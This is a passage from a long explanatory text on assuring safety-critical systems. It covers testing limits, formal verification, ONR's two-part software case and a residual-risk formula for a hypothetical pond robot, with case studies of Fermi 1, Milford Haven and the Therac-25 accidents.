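Some industries aim for much lower failure rates than any of these. For the most critical functions on an airliner, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that nobody could show by testing that software meets such a target. For 99% confidence, the software would have to run for 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which is about 525,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take 525 years.

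Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of avoiding the testing by writing several versions of the program and multiplying their failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and establishing that would take just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In their analysis, an observer who starts with no useful opinion about a program and then watches it run without failure for some period should give only about even odds that it will survive another period of the same length. A year without failure is therefore weak evidence about the next ten years, let alone the next 100,000. An observer who starts with a strong belief in the program can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of that confidence comes from the initial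 belief, which needs its own evidence.

These arguments don't show that the software is unreliable. Littlewood, who also chaired the 1998 study group, accepted there that computers had a successful record in safety-critical work. But Littlewood and colleagues thought this record was far too short to show that any of the systems was free of dangerous design faults. They described the reliability that developers can demonstrate for software as "quite modest" and recommended that safety cases not depend on more than that.

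Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now explicitly limits the reliability that can be claimed for computer-based safety systems. It considers a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001 the lowest that anyone can justify for a single system, though it allows that advances in software engineering might support a lower figure. A system without a sufficiently robust justification gets credit for a pfd of only about 0.3, so the risk assessment assumes that it will fail on about three demands in ten, however reliable it actually is.

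Between these limits, the pfd an operator can claim depends on the quality of its case. ONR initially expects a pfd of 0.01 for a system in the middle of its three safety classes, but an operator with stronger evidence may claim 0.001 for the same device.

In the example with a required pfd of 0.005, a sophisticated system that truly fails once in 10,000 demands would be inadequate if the evidence supported a claim of only 0.01. A cruder device with a true pfd of 0.004 would be adequate if the evidence supported that figure.

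### Proving instead of sampling

Formal verification avoids the counting problem by using mathematics to cover all the states at once. Model checking, which section 1 described for the pond robot's rules, can run out of time or memory when there are too many states to search. Theorem proving doesn't require visiting the states one by one.

Railway signalling is a good example. An *interlocking* stops signallers from setting conflicting routes or moving a set of points under a train. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes SafeCap, a tool that checks the software rules for a particular stretch of British railway. A typical interlocking has around 2²⁰⁰⁰ potentially reachable states, a number with more than 600 digits.

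SafeCap checks *inductive invariants*, which are properties that are true when the system starts and that no single update can make false. One of them is that the software commands a set of points to move only after confirming that all the track sections over those points are clear. A property that meets both conditions is always true, so the prover has to consider each kind of update only once for each property. With about 50 properties and 10,000 updates, there are around 500,000 small proofs, which a computer can attempt in minutes.

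By 2022, engineers had used SafeCap on 26 British interlockings, six in trials and 20 in live projects. In the trials it consistently found the known errors, including some that engineers had planted, and took minutes where manual checking would have taken weeks. It also found places where the software was safe only because of rules for an apparently unrelated part of the layout. Someone could later change those rules without realising that they mattered. A conventional test might never reveal such a weakness, because the railway is safe until the change.

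SafeCap checks the interlocking's software against signalling principles that experts have designed to keep the risk acceptable. This is narrower than proving that trains will not collide, which Iliasov and colleagues regard as almost hopeless, partly because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass red signals. The principles differ between regions and change over time. Separate safety cases cover the interlocking's hardware and its wiring to the trackside equipment. The proof also assumes that the track plan is accurate and that SafeCap's purpose-built prover works. When Iliasov and colleagues wrote their paper, the railway was using SafeCap only to supplement manual checks and tests, and the team was preparing a safety case for letting it replace some of them.

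A proof shows that a model of the system meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. It can't show that the sensors are accurate or that the specification describes what people need. Elks and colleagues therefore insist that no software is dependable without extensive testing, even if someone has proved it correct.

Complex systems are hard to analyse completely, so computer security engineers adopted the rule of keeping the part that enforces security small. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. The rest of the computer can then be as complicated as its users want, provided that security depends only on this mechanism.

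For decades, even a small part of a system was hard to prove correct. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reported a proof that the core of an operating system matched its specification. The core had about 8,700 lines of C code, while the proof had about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. The proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written low-level code were correct. Because verification took so much work, the only practical choice was to keep the critical part small.

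### The British two-part case for software

None of these methods is sufficient alone, so ONR expects operators to combine them in a two-part case. *Production excellence* is evidence that the developer built the system well. *Independent confidence building* is evidence from other people who examined the result.

To demonstrate production excellence, the operator must show that the developer followed current standards for safety software, had a proper quality management system and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check it before delivery to the site. After installation, ONR expects a long period of further testing, for example 12 months before active commissioning for the most important class of reactor safety system. If the developer's process had weaknesses, the operator must compensate with extra work that targets them.

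Evidence that a good process was followed provides only limited support on its own, because such a process makes errors less likely but doesn't show how many remain. Littlewood and colleagues concluded in 1998 that compliance with the standards of the time was not enough to confirm that a system was fit for its purpose.

In the second part, a team independent of the suppliers checks the finished software, preferably with different methods and tools from the developer's. For the lowest safety class, a review of the design may be enough. For the middle class, analysts may also trace how control and data flow through the program. For the highest, ONR also expects formal inspections and checks of behaviour at boundary values and when errors occur. Statistical testing can be used in either part.

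The two parts can undermine as well as support each other. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, they suggest that the production process was worse than the operator thought. ONR then expects the operator to correct the faults, find out whether similar errors arose elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks. ONR also allows strength in one part to reduce what the other needs, but not to replace it.

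A small device can be hard to verify under this scheme. *Smart devices* are bought-in instruments, such as pressure sensors, with a built-in microprocessor whose functions the buyer can't change. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK*, notes that much of the evidence about them is the manufacturer's confidential property. For the two higher classes, ONR initially expects independent analysis of the source code, so the operator may need a commercial agreement and a non-disclosure agreement to see it. A manufacturer with few nuclear customers has little reason to cooperate. The operator might therefore find it easier to verify a larger program of its own than a small one it isn't allowed to read.

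For low-reliability uses, certificates from accredited test houses may support the case, but the operator must still check that they apply to the intended use. In general, ONR wants operators to justify using a computer in a safety system at all, because its complexity makes adequate safety harder to demonstrate. In return, a computer might provide diagnostics that reveal faults that would stay hidden in a plain relay until the next inspection.

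### Do better proof tools make simplicity less important?

The case for simple measures has depended heavily on how much work it takes to prove that code is correct. If proving 8,700 lines takes 20 person-years, engineers have good reason to write fewer lines. But in 2025 and 2026 AI systems began to produce long machine-checked proofs, which could make it practical to verify programs that were previously far too large.

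Nobody has to trust the AI system that writes such a proof, because a separate program, the proof checker, examines every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The essential part of the checker can be small enough for engineers to examine. This is much like a reference monitor, in that a small program accepts or rejects the output of a very complicated system.

The objection therefore seems right for many programs. The pond robot's rule-based steering is a good candidate for proof, because its designers can state what it should do and, in 2023, mainly lacked the tools to prove that it does so. A site that rejected such a system just because the code was long would be relying on an outdated estimate of how much work verification takes. Easier proofs also make it practical to verify a program again after every change, which SafeCap can already do for interlockings.

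The FAA's guidance is stricter and classifies chips as simple or complex by their design content, regardless of how they were verified. The FAA acknowledges that, under DO-254's own definition, a chip with complex functions could in theory count as simple if a formal tool had verified it exhaustively, but it doesn't allow that classification. A manufacturer with such a proof can still use the chip on an aircraft if it produces the fuller evidence required for complex devices, some of which concerns whether the requirements are correct. The NRC is more flexible and lets applicants propose methods other than complete testing or diverse equipment if they can justify them technically. A formal proof could presumably form part of such a proposal.

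The FAA has good reason to be cautious, because a machine-checked proof can be valid and still prove the wrong thing. Littlewood and colleagues found that errors in establishing and specifying requirements generally have the most serious effects, and a system proved to meet a mistaken specification will contain the same mistake. An AI system could draft the specification or look for its odd consequences, but a person who understands the plant still has to decide whether the specification describes the right behaviour.

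Simplicity is valuable here because it keeps the specification short enough for people to check. The specification for a set of whiskers is roughly "if any switch operates, cut the power within a stated time", and an operator can judge it in a minute. A specification for steering round obstacles has to cover moving objects, dead ends, faulty sensors and two obstacles at once. A long program may now be reasonable to verify if its specification is short, but a long specification is still a problem because people have to read it and notice what is missing.

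Some measures can't be proved correct because nobody can adequately specify what they should do. A mathematician can state precisely what it means for a program to sort a list, but nobody has a complete definition, in terms of pixels, of an image that contains an obstacle. A proof might show that small changes in brightness won't alter an image classifier's answer for a particular image, but not that the answer is right. The main evidence would still have to come from testing the classifier on realistic demands, and it would have to handle 4,603 of them without a failure to support a probability of failure on demand of 0.001.

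## Comparing the risk that remains with each option

An engineer who knows a measure's probability of failure on demand (pfd) still can't tell how much risk it will leave. That also depends on its coverage and on any harm it causes itself. One formula combines the three:

harmful events a year = D × [(1 − c) + c × p] + h

Here D is the number of demands a year, c is the coverage, p is the pfd and h is the number of harmful events the measure causes each year. The fraction of demands the measure can't deal with is 1 − c, and the fraction it could deal with but fails to is c × p. This formula, like the one for the required pfd, assumes that every missed demand ends in harm.

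A better relay would lower the whiskers' pfd, but it wouldn't fix a gap in coverage, such as whiskers too short to stop the pond robot at full speed.

### The pond robot in numbers

Anderson and Dennis gave no reliability figures for either of their methods, so all the figures here are invented. As before, the robot heads for the pond's structure twice a year and the site tolerates 0.01 harmful collisions a year. Suppose the whiskers cover 0.998 of these approaches, the exceptions being things like thin cables that slip between them, and the evidence supports a pfd of 0.002. If the whiskers cause no harm themselves, they leave

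2 × [(1 − 0.998) + 0.998 × 0.002] ≈ 0.0080 collisions a year,

or about one in 125 years, which meets the target.

The rule-based system can detect obstacles from further away, so suppose its coverage is 0.9995. If its true pfd is 0.0001, it leaves only 0.0012 collisions a year. But if the evidence supports a pfd of only 0.01, the most the site can claim is

2 × [(1 − 0.9995) + 0.9995 × 0.01] ≈ 0.021 collisions a year,

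which is more than twice the target. The table splits each result into its two sources:

| Option | Coverage | Pfd | Collisions a year from gaps in coverage | Collisions a year from failures | Total | Within 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0 | – | 2 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Whiskers | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0080 | Yes |
| Rule-based system, true pfd | 0.9995 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 | Yes, but nobody can show it |
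| Rule-based system, claimable pfd | 0.9995 | 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0200 | 0.0210 | No |
| Whiskers with poorer coverage | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.0400 | 0.0039 | 0.0439 | No |

The rule-based system fails here only because the site lacks evidence. It would pass if the site could claim a pfd of about 0.0045. Supporting that claim at 99% confidence would take roughly 1,000 successful demands in a row.

The last row is for a different pond, where loose cables hang in the water and one approach in 50 is towards a cable the whiskers can't detect. The whiskers leave about 0.044 collisions a year there, and improving the relay can't bring them within the target, because the cables alone account for 0.04. With two demands a year, any measure needs a coverage of at least 0.995 to meet the target, however reliable it is. The whiskers, with their pfd of 0.002, need about 0.997.

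In that pond, the rule-based system leaves less risk than the whiskers even at its claimable pfd, though neither is adequate. With these figures, the rule-based system is the better option whenever the whiskers' coverage is below about 0.991. A site that chose the whiskers because they were easy to test would have missed this, because those tests don't measure coverage.

Coverage is also harder to establish than a pfd. A team might list 500 kinds of obstacle, find that the whiskers can feel 499 of them, and conclude that the coverage is 0.998. That would be right only if the list were complete and the robot met every kind equally often, but the one kind the whiskers can't feel could be the most common in the pond.

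One way round this is to test the whole task by sending the robot towards a random sample of realistic obstacles, including cables. This measures coverage and pfd together, whereas pressing the whiskers by hand measures only p. The site only needs the combined figure to be 0.005 or less, so it doesn't have to measure them separately.

### Harm that the measure causes

The whiskers leave 0.0080 collisions a year against a target of 0.01, so the site has only 0.002 a year to spare for h, which spurious activation could easily use up. Suppose one needless stop in 1,000 ends in a harmful collision because the robot drifts into something while it has no power. Two needless stops a year would then use the whole margin, and ten would add 0.01 collisions a year, bringing the total to 0.018.

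Designers often have to accept more needless activations to miss fewer hazards. In the rule-based system, the 1-out-of-2 voter makes a missed obstacle less likely but passes on false alarms from both the classifier and the sensor. If the classifier raised 20 false alarms a year and the sensor 2, the robot could make up to 22 needless turns a year. A turn is less disruptive than a stop, but it might take the robot towards something that neither device has noticed.

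Some of the harm won't come from collisions. ONR expects operators to consider conventional risks as well as nuclear ones, and to look at each group of people exposed. When the whiskers strand the robot, somebody may have to lean over a fuel pond to get it back. A study that counts only collisions will leave out the risk of that job. It is probably better to estimate this risk separately, because adding it to h would be misleading unless the harm is about as serious as a collision.

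The history of Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor beside Lake Erie in Michigan, suggests that even a plain metal plate, with nothing to trip or misread, can cause an accident. Sodium entered the reactor through a chamber below the core, where a conical guide turned the flow upwards. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the guide was also meant to spread out falling fuel if the core melted, making a renewed chain reaction less likely. Zirconium plates covered the guide to protect it from the heat. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, dates their installation to 1959.

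In October 1966, while the operators were raising the reactor's power, a loose plate blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel. The NRC's site history, *Fermi*, records that two fuel subassemblies started to melt, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. There was no abnormal release to the environment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* reports that later calculations and experiments indicated the plate had blocked about 97% of the flow through those two subassemblies. The reactor did not restart for three years and nine months.

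Finding the cause took much of that time. *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Costello, 1969) reports that workers removed a loose triangular plate, one of six, in March 1968. That November they drained the sodium, inspected a part of the chamber that fuel had previously hidden, and found that a second plate had come off. The second plate was more likely to have caused the blockage because it was bent and had a broad flat surface, but nobody knew when it had come loose.

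The other four plates were still firmly in place, but the project removed them anyway. Workers melted the heads of the screws with a tool that reached down through a 6-inch hole in the reactor's shield, then prised the plates off. The project also added flow guards at the inlets of all the subassemblies in the high-pressure part of the core, as well as new monitoring equipment, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969). The committee agreed that the guards made the plant safer. Touran notes that most later reactors of this kind have had inlets with holes in the sides, which a single loose part can't easily cover.

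The formula helps explain what was wrong with the plates. They could do good only if the core melted and fell on them. Suppose the designers expected that once in 10,000 years. If the two accidents were equally harmful, the plates would do more good than harm only if they came loose and blocked the flow less than once in 10,000 years. That would be hard to ensure with screws in fast-flowing sodium. But molten fuel collecting under the core would be worse than two damaged subassemblies. If it were 100 times worse, the plates could cause the smaller accident up to once in 100 years before they did more harm than good.

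No one can estimate from one accident at one reactor how often such plates come loose. But the accident shows that engineers can't set h to zero just because a measure is passive. They should be especially careful with a measure against a very rare event, because the measure has few chances to help but can cause harm the whole time it is in place.

Software has a similar problem. Surfing Complexity's *Over-engineering as a safety technique* quotes the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who observed that safety measures have sometimes caused the catastrophes they were meant to prevent. Hoare added that nobody knows how much of the code in a large system is an extra precaution, or how much that code reduces reliability.

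### People who switch it off, wear it out or stop listening

The formula treats p as a fixed number, but in service it depends on the people who maintain the measure and work with it. A technician might leave the relay bypassed after a repair. A supervisor might switch the whiskers off to finish surveying a cluttered corner where they keep tripping. If the whiskers are off for a share f of the robot's operating time, their effective pfd becomes

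f + (1 − f) × p.

If the whiskers are off 1% of the time, the effective pfd rises from 0.002 to about 0.012, and the expected collisions rise from 0.0080 to 0.028 a year. That is more than the 0.021 the site could claim for the rule-based system. To stay within the target, the whiskers can be off only about 0.1% of the time, or one hour in a thousand.

Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that the robot is no more likely to hit something while the whiskers are off. People tend to disable a guard where it interrupts them most, which for the whiskers means close to the walls. Anderson and Dennis don't estimate how often operators would disable the whiskers, so a site would need records from similar equipment to estimate f. The rule-based system lets the survey continue, so supervisors would have less reason to switch it off. This is one of the better arguments for a more complicated measure,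 and laboratory tests alone wouldn't show it.

Operators can also weaken a measure gradually, without turning it off. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) works through an example with made-up data. An aircraft taxies along a runway using a neural network that estimates its position from camera images. One safeguard disconnects the network if it performs badly, and another applies the emergency brakes. To get more aircraft through, the operator lets the network stay connected for longer. The estimated chance of leaving the side of the runway rises by about half, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi operations, too small a change to move the risk into a different category on the operator's chart.

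Then the operator also delays the emergency braking, and the chance rises to about 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the original figure. The operator might not notice, because there is still a 79% chance that the next 1,000 taxi operations will all end safely, and each safe operation will seem to confirm that the changes were harmless. Denney and Pai call this *practical drift*. Their remedy is to keep counting failures against the original requirement after somebody relaxes it. A pond site could do the same by logging every approach that the whiskers would have stopped under their original settings.

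An alarm depends on people even more than a guard does, because it achieves nothing unless somebody responds. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that in the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

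Each alarm presumably seemed a sensible precaution to whoever installed it. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to read an alarm, work out what it means and act. Two operators could then handle 44 alarms in 11 minutes, or 16% of the 275. If they picked alarms at random, their probability of missing any particular one would be 0.84, even if they would miss it only one time in ten on a quiet day. Good prioritisation would improve the odds for the alarms that matter. But a team that evaluates each new alarm as though it would be the only one sounding will find nearly all of them worth adding, because it leaves out of h the harm each alarm does to the others.

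Alarms were only part of the problem. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, inadequate maintenance, and displays that gave no overview of the process. The plant had been modified without an assessment of the possible consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The explosion therefore shouldn't be blamed on too many safety measures, though the number of alarms made it harder for the operators to recover from problems that had other causes.

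### Stating the uncertainty

A result like 0.0080 looks more precise than it is. ONR expects risk assessments to take account of uncertainty, and for cost-benefit analysis it recommends *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the inputs to see how much the result moves. The same exercise is useful here. For each input, the engineer works out how far it could change before the whiskers failed the test, with the others held constant:

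| Input for the whiskers | Value used | Limit for meeting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Demands a year | 2 | No more than 2.5 |
| Coverage | 0.998 | At least 0.997 |
| Pfd | 0.002 | No more than 0.003 |
| Collisions a year that the whiskers cause | 0 | No more than 0.002 |

These margins are thin, and the first is probably the most worrying because sites often estimate the frequency of demands from a short record. If the site has watched the robot for one year and counted two demands, the true average could be as high as 6.3 a year at 95% confidence. (With that average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing two or fewer, assuming demands arise independently at a constant rate.) At 6.3 demands a year, the whiskers would leave about 0.025 collisions a year, which would be too many. The site would need a longer record, realistic trials of the navigation, or a better guard.

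The choice between a claimable pfd and a best guess can also decide the outcome. Suppose the rule-based system has passed 459 realistic tests without a failure. The claimable pfd, at 99% confidence, is 0.01, which leaves 0.021 collisions a year, too many for the system to pass. The best guess from the same tests, at 50% confidence, is 0.0015, which leaves 0.0040 collisions a year, and the system passes comfortably.

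The adequacy test should use the more cautious figure. A best guess has an even chance of being too optimistic, so it doesn't show that a measure is good enough. It also relies on prior beliefs, and the people with the strongest beliefs about a new system are often the ones who built it. With the cautious figure, a developer who wants a better result has to produce better evidence.

A site that always uses claimable figures will sometimes turn down the safer option. If the rule-based system really does have a pfd of 0.0001, a site that rejects it in favour of the whiskers will have nearly seven times as many collisions. The site can't know when it is making this mistake, but it can find out where more testing would be most valuable. Here the best guess for the rule-based system is half the figure for the whiskers, so a few hundred more tests could be well worth the money.

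Best estimates are therefore still useful, but not for deciding whether a measure passes. ONR makes a similar division when it suggests that complex, high-hazard plants add a probabilistic analysis to the more cautious design basis analysis. An engineer choosing between two adequate options, or deciding which weakness to fix first, would do better with realistic figures for each, because a cautious figure can't be compared fairly with a realistic one.

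Too much caution can also build up unnoticed. If the engineer uses a 99% bound for each of the demands, the coverage and the pfd, the result will usually be more pessimistic than a 99% bound, because all three are unlikely to be that bad at once. The engineer can get a more accurate bound by giving each input a probability distribution, combining the distributions through the formula, and taking the 99% bound from the result.

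Denney and Pai describe their safeguards with ranges like these, though their prototype software used only the averages in the calculation. In their example, the safeguard that disconnects the neural network failed in 8 of 32 tests. The resulting range has an average pfd of 0.25, but its upper 95% limit is about 0.38. An operator who used 0.25 in an adequacy test would be relying on a figure that 32 tests don't firmly support.

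## How much weight simplicity deserves in its own right

Sometimes a simple measure and a complex one leave the same estimated risk. Suppose more testing lets the site claim a probability of failure on demand of 0.0035 for the pond robot's rule-based system. With a coverage of 0.9995, the system would leave about 0.0080 collisions a year, the same as the whiskers. The whiskers have far fewer parts, and many engineers would choose them for that reason alone.

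Giving simplicity extra weight might count it twice. The whiskers already got credit for being simple, because testers could press a switch thousands of times and analysts knew how a relay fails. Simplicity deserves further weight only if it reduces some risk that the figure of 0.0080 doesn't include.

### Fewer places for a fault

A device with few parts and few internal states has few places where a fault can arise. Sha (2001), a computer scientist, built a formula on this idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Course slides based on Sha's own, University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, start from three postulates: complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every project has a finite budget. The probability that a program runs for a time t without failing is then

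R(t) = exp(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort its developers put in, and k is a constant that sets the scale. The failure rate is kC/E, so doubling the complexity doubles it and doubling the effort halves it.

Say that a program with C = 1 and E = 1 fails once in 10 years on average, which makes k equal to 0.1 a year. The formula gives these results:

| Design | Complexity | Effort | Chance of a year without failure |
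|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 1 | 1 | 90.5% |
| The same program with twice the effort | 1 | 2 | 95.1% |
| A much simpler program | 0.1 | 1 | 99.0% |
| Three versions that vote, with full effort on each | 1 each | 1 each | 97.5% |
| Three versions that vote and share the effort | 1 each | ⅓ each | 83.3% |

The voting designs work when at least two of the three versions work, which has probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r) if each version works with probability r. In the last row, three versions sharing one budget do worse than a single program, even though the calculation favors them by assuming that they fail independently. Sha's answer was to pair a complex controller with a simple one, which the next section covers.

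The slides justify the formula by its agreement with the postulates rather than by failure records. A formula with C² in place of C would agree with them equally well. Nobody has a good unit for C either. Because only the ratio of C to E matters, a program ten times as complex is exactly as reliable if its developers put in ten times the effort. On that reading, complexity mainly increases the effort a program needs, and it becomes dangerous when the budget can't cover that effort.

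Once the site has test results, it needs this kind of reasoning much less, but the reasoning is still useful. Suppose one in ten rule-based systems and one in a hundred sets of whiskers have a hidden fault that makes them fail once in 200 demands, and the rest never fail. Both devices pass 459 tests. A faulty device has about a 10% chance of passing them all, so the probability of a fault falls to about 1.1% for the rule-based system and 0.1% for the whiskers. The tests support the same claim for both, a pfd of 0.01, but the rule-based system is still about ten times as likely to be faulty.

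A site with good grounds for that "one in ten" could reasonably prefer the whiskers. Usually, though, a site will have only a general impression that complicated things go wrong more often. That impression is probably right on average, but it is weak evidence about a particular system that somebody has spent years verifying.

### What the estimate leaves out

An estimate of residual risk covers only the faults that somebody thought of or that a test could reveal. C. A. R. Hoare described this problem in a lecture that Essence of Software quotes. He said that one way to design software is to make it so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, and the other is to make it "so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies".

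Even a small doubt of this kind can outweigh the rest of the calculation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tests of the rule-based system missed something important about the real pond, and that the system would then fail on half its demands. That adds 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.01 collisions a year, more than the original 0.0080. A 0.1% chance of the same problem with the whiskers adds only 0.001.

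ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, makes a similar argument in Appendix D. It distinguishes a system's *dependability*, how far people could rely on it, from *dependence*, how far they actually do. Nobody knows a system's dependability exactly, so dependence has to stay below it by a safety margin. The more complex the system, the less certain its dependability and the larger the margin has to be.

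ONR thinks many disputes with operators come from confusing a prediction of how often a system will fail with the failure rate the plant should be able to tolerate. An inspector who credits a software system with a probability of failure on demand of only 0.3 wants the plant to be safe even if that particular system turns out to be that bad, and isn't predicting that it will be. ONR allows a smaller margin for simple hard-wired equipment because engineers have a much better idea of how long it lasts.

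But ONR accepts some complicated components. Its example is a microprocessor that shuts a plant down when the temperature gets too high. Few people understand exactly how a microprocessor works, or how a wire conducts electricity, but long experience can justify trusting both. The experience has to be with the same version of the chip, because manufacturers sometimes change a chip's construction without changing its function. The program only has to read a temperature, compare it with a limit and set an output, which ONR considers simple enough.

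The difficulty starts when a designer puts several such functions on one processor, because they become harder to understand together and a single fault can disable them all. Self-testing is also awkward, because ONR strongly favours it but wants designers to ensure that the testing program can never take control of the safety function, however complicated the testing becomes.

ONR values simplicity because it helps people readily understand whatever is new in a design. That justifies a wider margin for a system that people understand poorly, but not marking down a familiar device because it contains millions of transistors. A site that uses a cautious claimable pfd has already included part of the margin, so it should add more only for the doubts that its tests couldn't settle.

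### The Therac-25 accidents

Two radiotherapy machines that shared a software fault provide the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much weight simplicity deserves. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, government records and letters.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited designed the Therac-25 to treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the beam had to hit a target to produce X-rays and a filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge overdose.

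The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this work and chose not to duplicate all the hardware. Hospitals installed eleven of the new machines, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses.

The first was a woman in Marietta, Georgia, who told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician said this was impossible. A hospital physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a typical treatment dose is about 200.

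In July 1985 a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five times during one treatment, indicating each time that it had delivered no dose. The operator kept pressing the key to proceed, which was normal practice. AECL couldn't reproduce the problem but suspected a faulty microswitch, so it changed the switch arrangement and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner report that a consultant to the clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position. The Canadian radiation authority asked for one in November, but AECL didn't install one.

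That December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. The hospital's physicist later explained that staff had not believed an overdose caused it, because AECL had added safety devices and told them this was an enormous improvement.

The next two accidents, in Tyler, Texas, finally exposed a software fault. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program that set the beam could miss a change made and completed during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient a second time. He died five months later. In April the same thing happened to another patient,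 who died within three weeks.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator practised the edit until they could type it fast enough to produce the malfunction at will. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager explained how fast the edit had to be typed.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then looked for the fault in a Therac-20. New students there had been blowing the machine's fuses, sometimes three times a week, since the centre acquired it. Borger found that certain ways of editing the treatment data triggered the same bug. On this machine, the protective circuits had stopped the beam from turning on.

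AECL was still working on its corrections when a sixth patient received an overdose, at Yakima in January 1987. This time the fault was in a counter that could only go up to 255. On every 256th pass it returned to zero, which made the program skip its check of the turntable. The operator pressed "set" at that moment. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April from complications of the overdose.

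The Tyler fault is unusually good evidence for hardware interlocks, because it killed patients on the Therac-25 and only blew fuses on the Therac-20. But the machines differed in other ways. The Therac-20 was an older design with a computer added, and its hardware had already been used clinically without one. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer, with a new type of accelerator and a higher maximum energy. One person had written the software, apparently with very little documentation. Its cryptic error messages were so common that operators had learned to continue treatment despite them, and AECL had no proper system for following up accident reports. These differences help explain why the overdoses continued for a year and a half, but not why the Therac-20's beam stayed off.

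The Therac-20's interlocks were both simpler than the software and independent of it. A second computer with its own sensors might also have stopped the beam, so we can't tell from the Therac-25 accidents how much of the interlocks' benefit came from simplicity. The interlocks also hid the software fault so well that nobody traced it until after the deaths in Texas, and by then AECL had reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25. Each time a simple guard acts, the site should find out why.

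AECL probably didn't need a special preference for simplicity to avoid the accidents. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and gave, without justification, a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ that the computer would select the wrong mode. If that was the probability per treatment, supporting it at 99% confidence would take more than a billion treatments without a failure. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to the book *Safeware*, that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. At the same confidence, even 50,000 successes would only support a claim of about one failure in 11,000 treatments, which is far too many when a failure can kill. Comparing the failure rates it could support for the software and for the interlocks should have led AECL to return to the interlocks.

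But organisations often don't make honest comparisons. Leveson (2017) reports in *The Therac-25* that for every software accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years, a risk assessment had persuaded decision makers that it couldn't happen. Investigators see only the assessments that failed, so this doesn't show how often such assessments are wrong, but it does show that a very low risk estimate is poor protection against a fault the assessment left out.

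### Looking after a measure for decades

People who never met the designers will have to test, repair and reconnect a safety measure. After a repair to the whiskers, a technician can push one and check that the propellers stop. ONR notes that engineers can more easily show that a simple system's routine tests are comprehensive, so a failure shouldn't last beyond the next test.

This can make a large difference. Suppose a device develops a disabling fault once in 50 years on average, or 0.02 times a year, and a technician tests it every month. A fault that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for half a month on average, so the pfd from these faults is about

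0.02 × (1/12) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0008.

Now suppose the monthly test misses one fault in ten, and the missed faults stay undetected until the overhaul done every ten years. They contribute 0.002 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.01, bringing the total to nearly 0.011. The device is no more likely to break, but it is out of action for about thirteen times as long.

A site that has included these faults, or operators disabling a measure, in the probability of failure on demand shouldn't count them again. But it can't measure in advance the skill of whoever will maintain the device in 2050, so simplicity deserves some extra weight, though perhaps less than engineers tend to assume. *Stabilization Without Simplification* (2026), a theoretical model of software evolution, describes how developers, tools and procedures can absorb complexity until handling it becomes routine. Airlines do something similar with very complicated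 aircraft. Nobody gets that much practice with a one-off robot that breaks twice a decade, so the argument for whiskers is stronger there.

### More devices, more interactions

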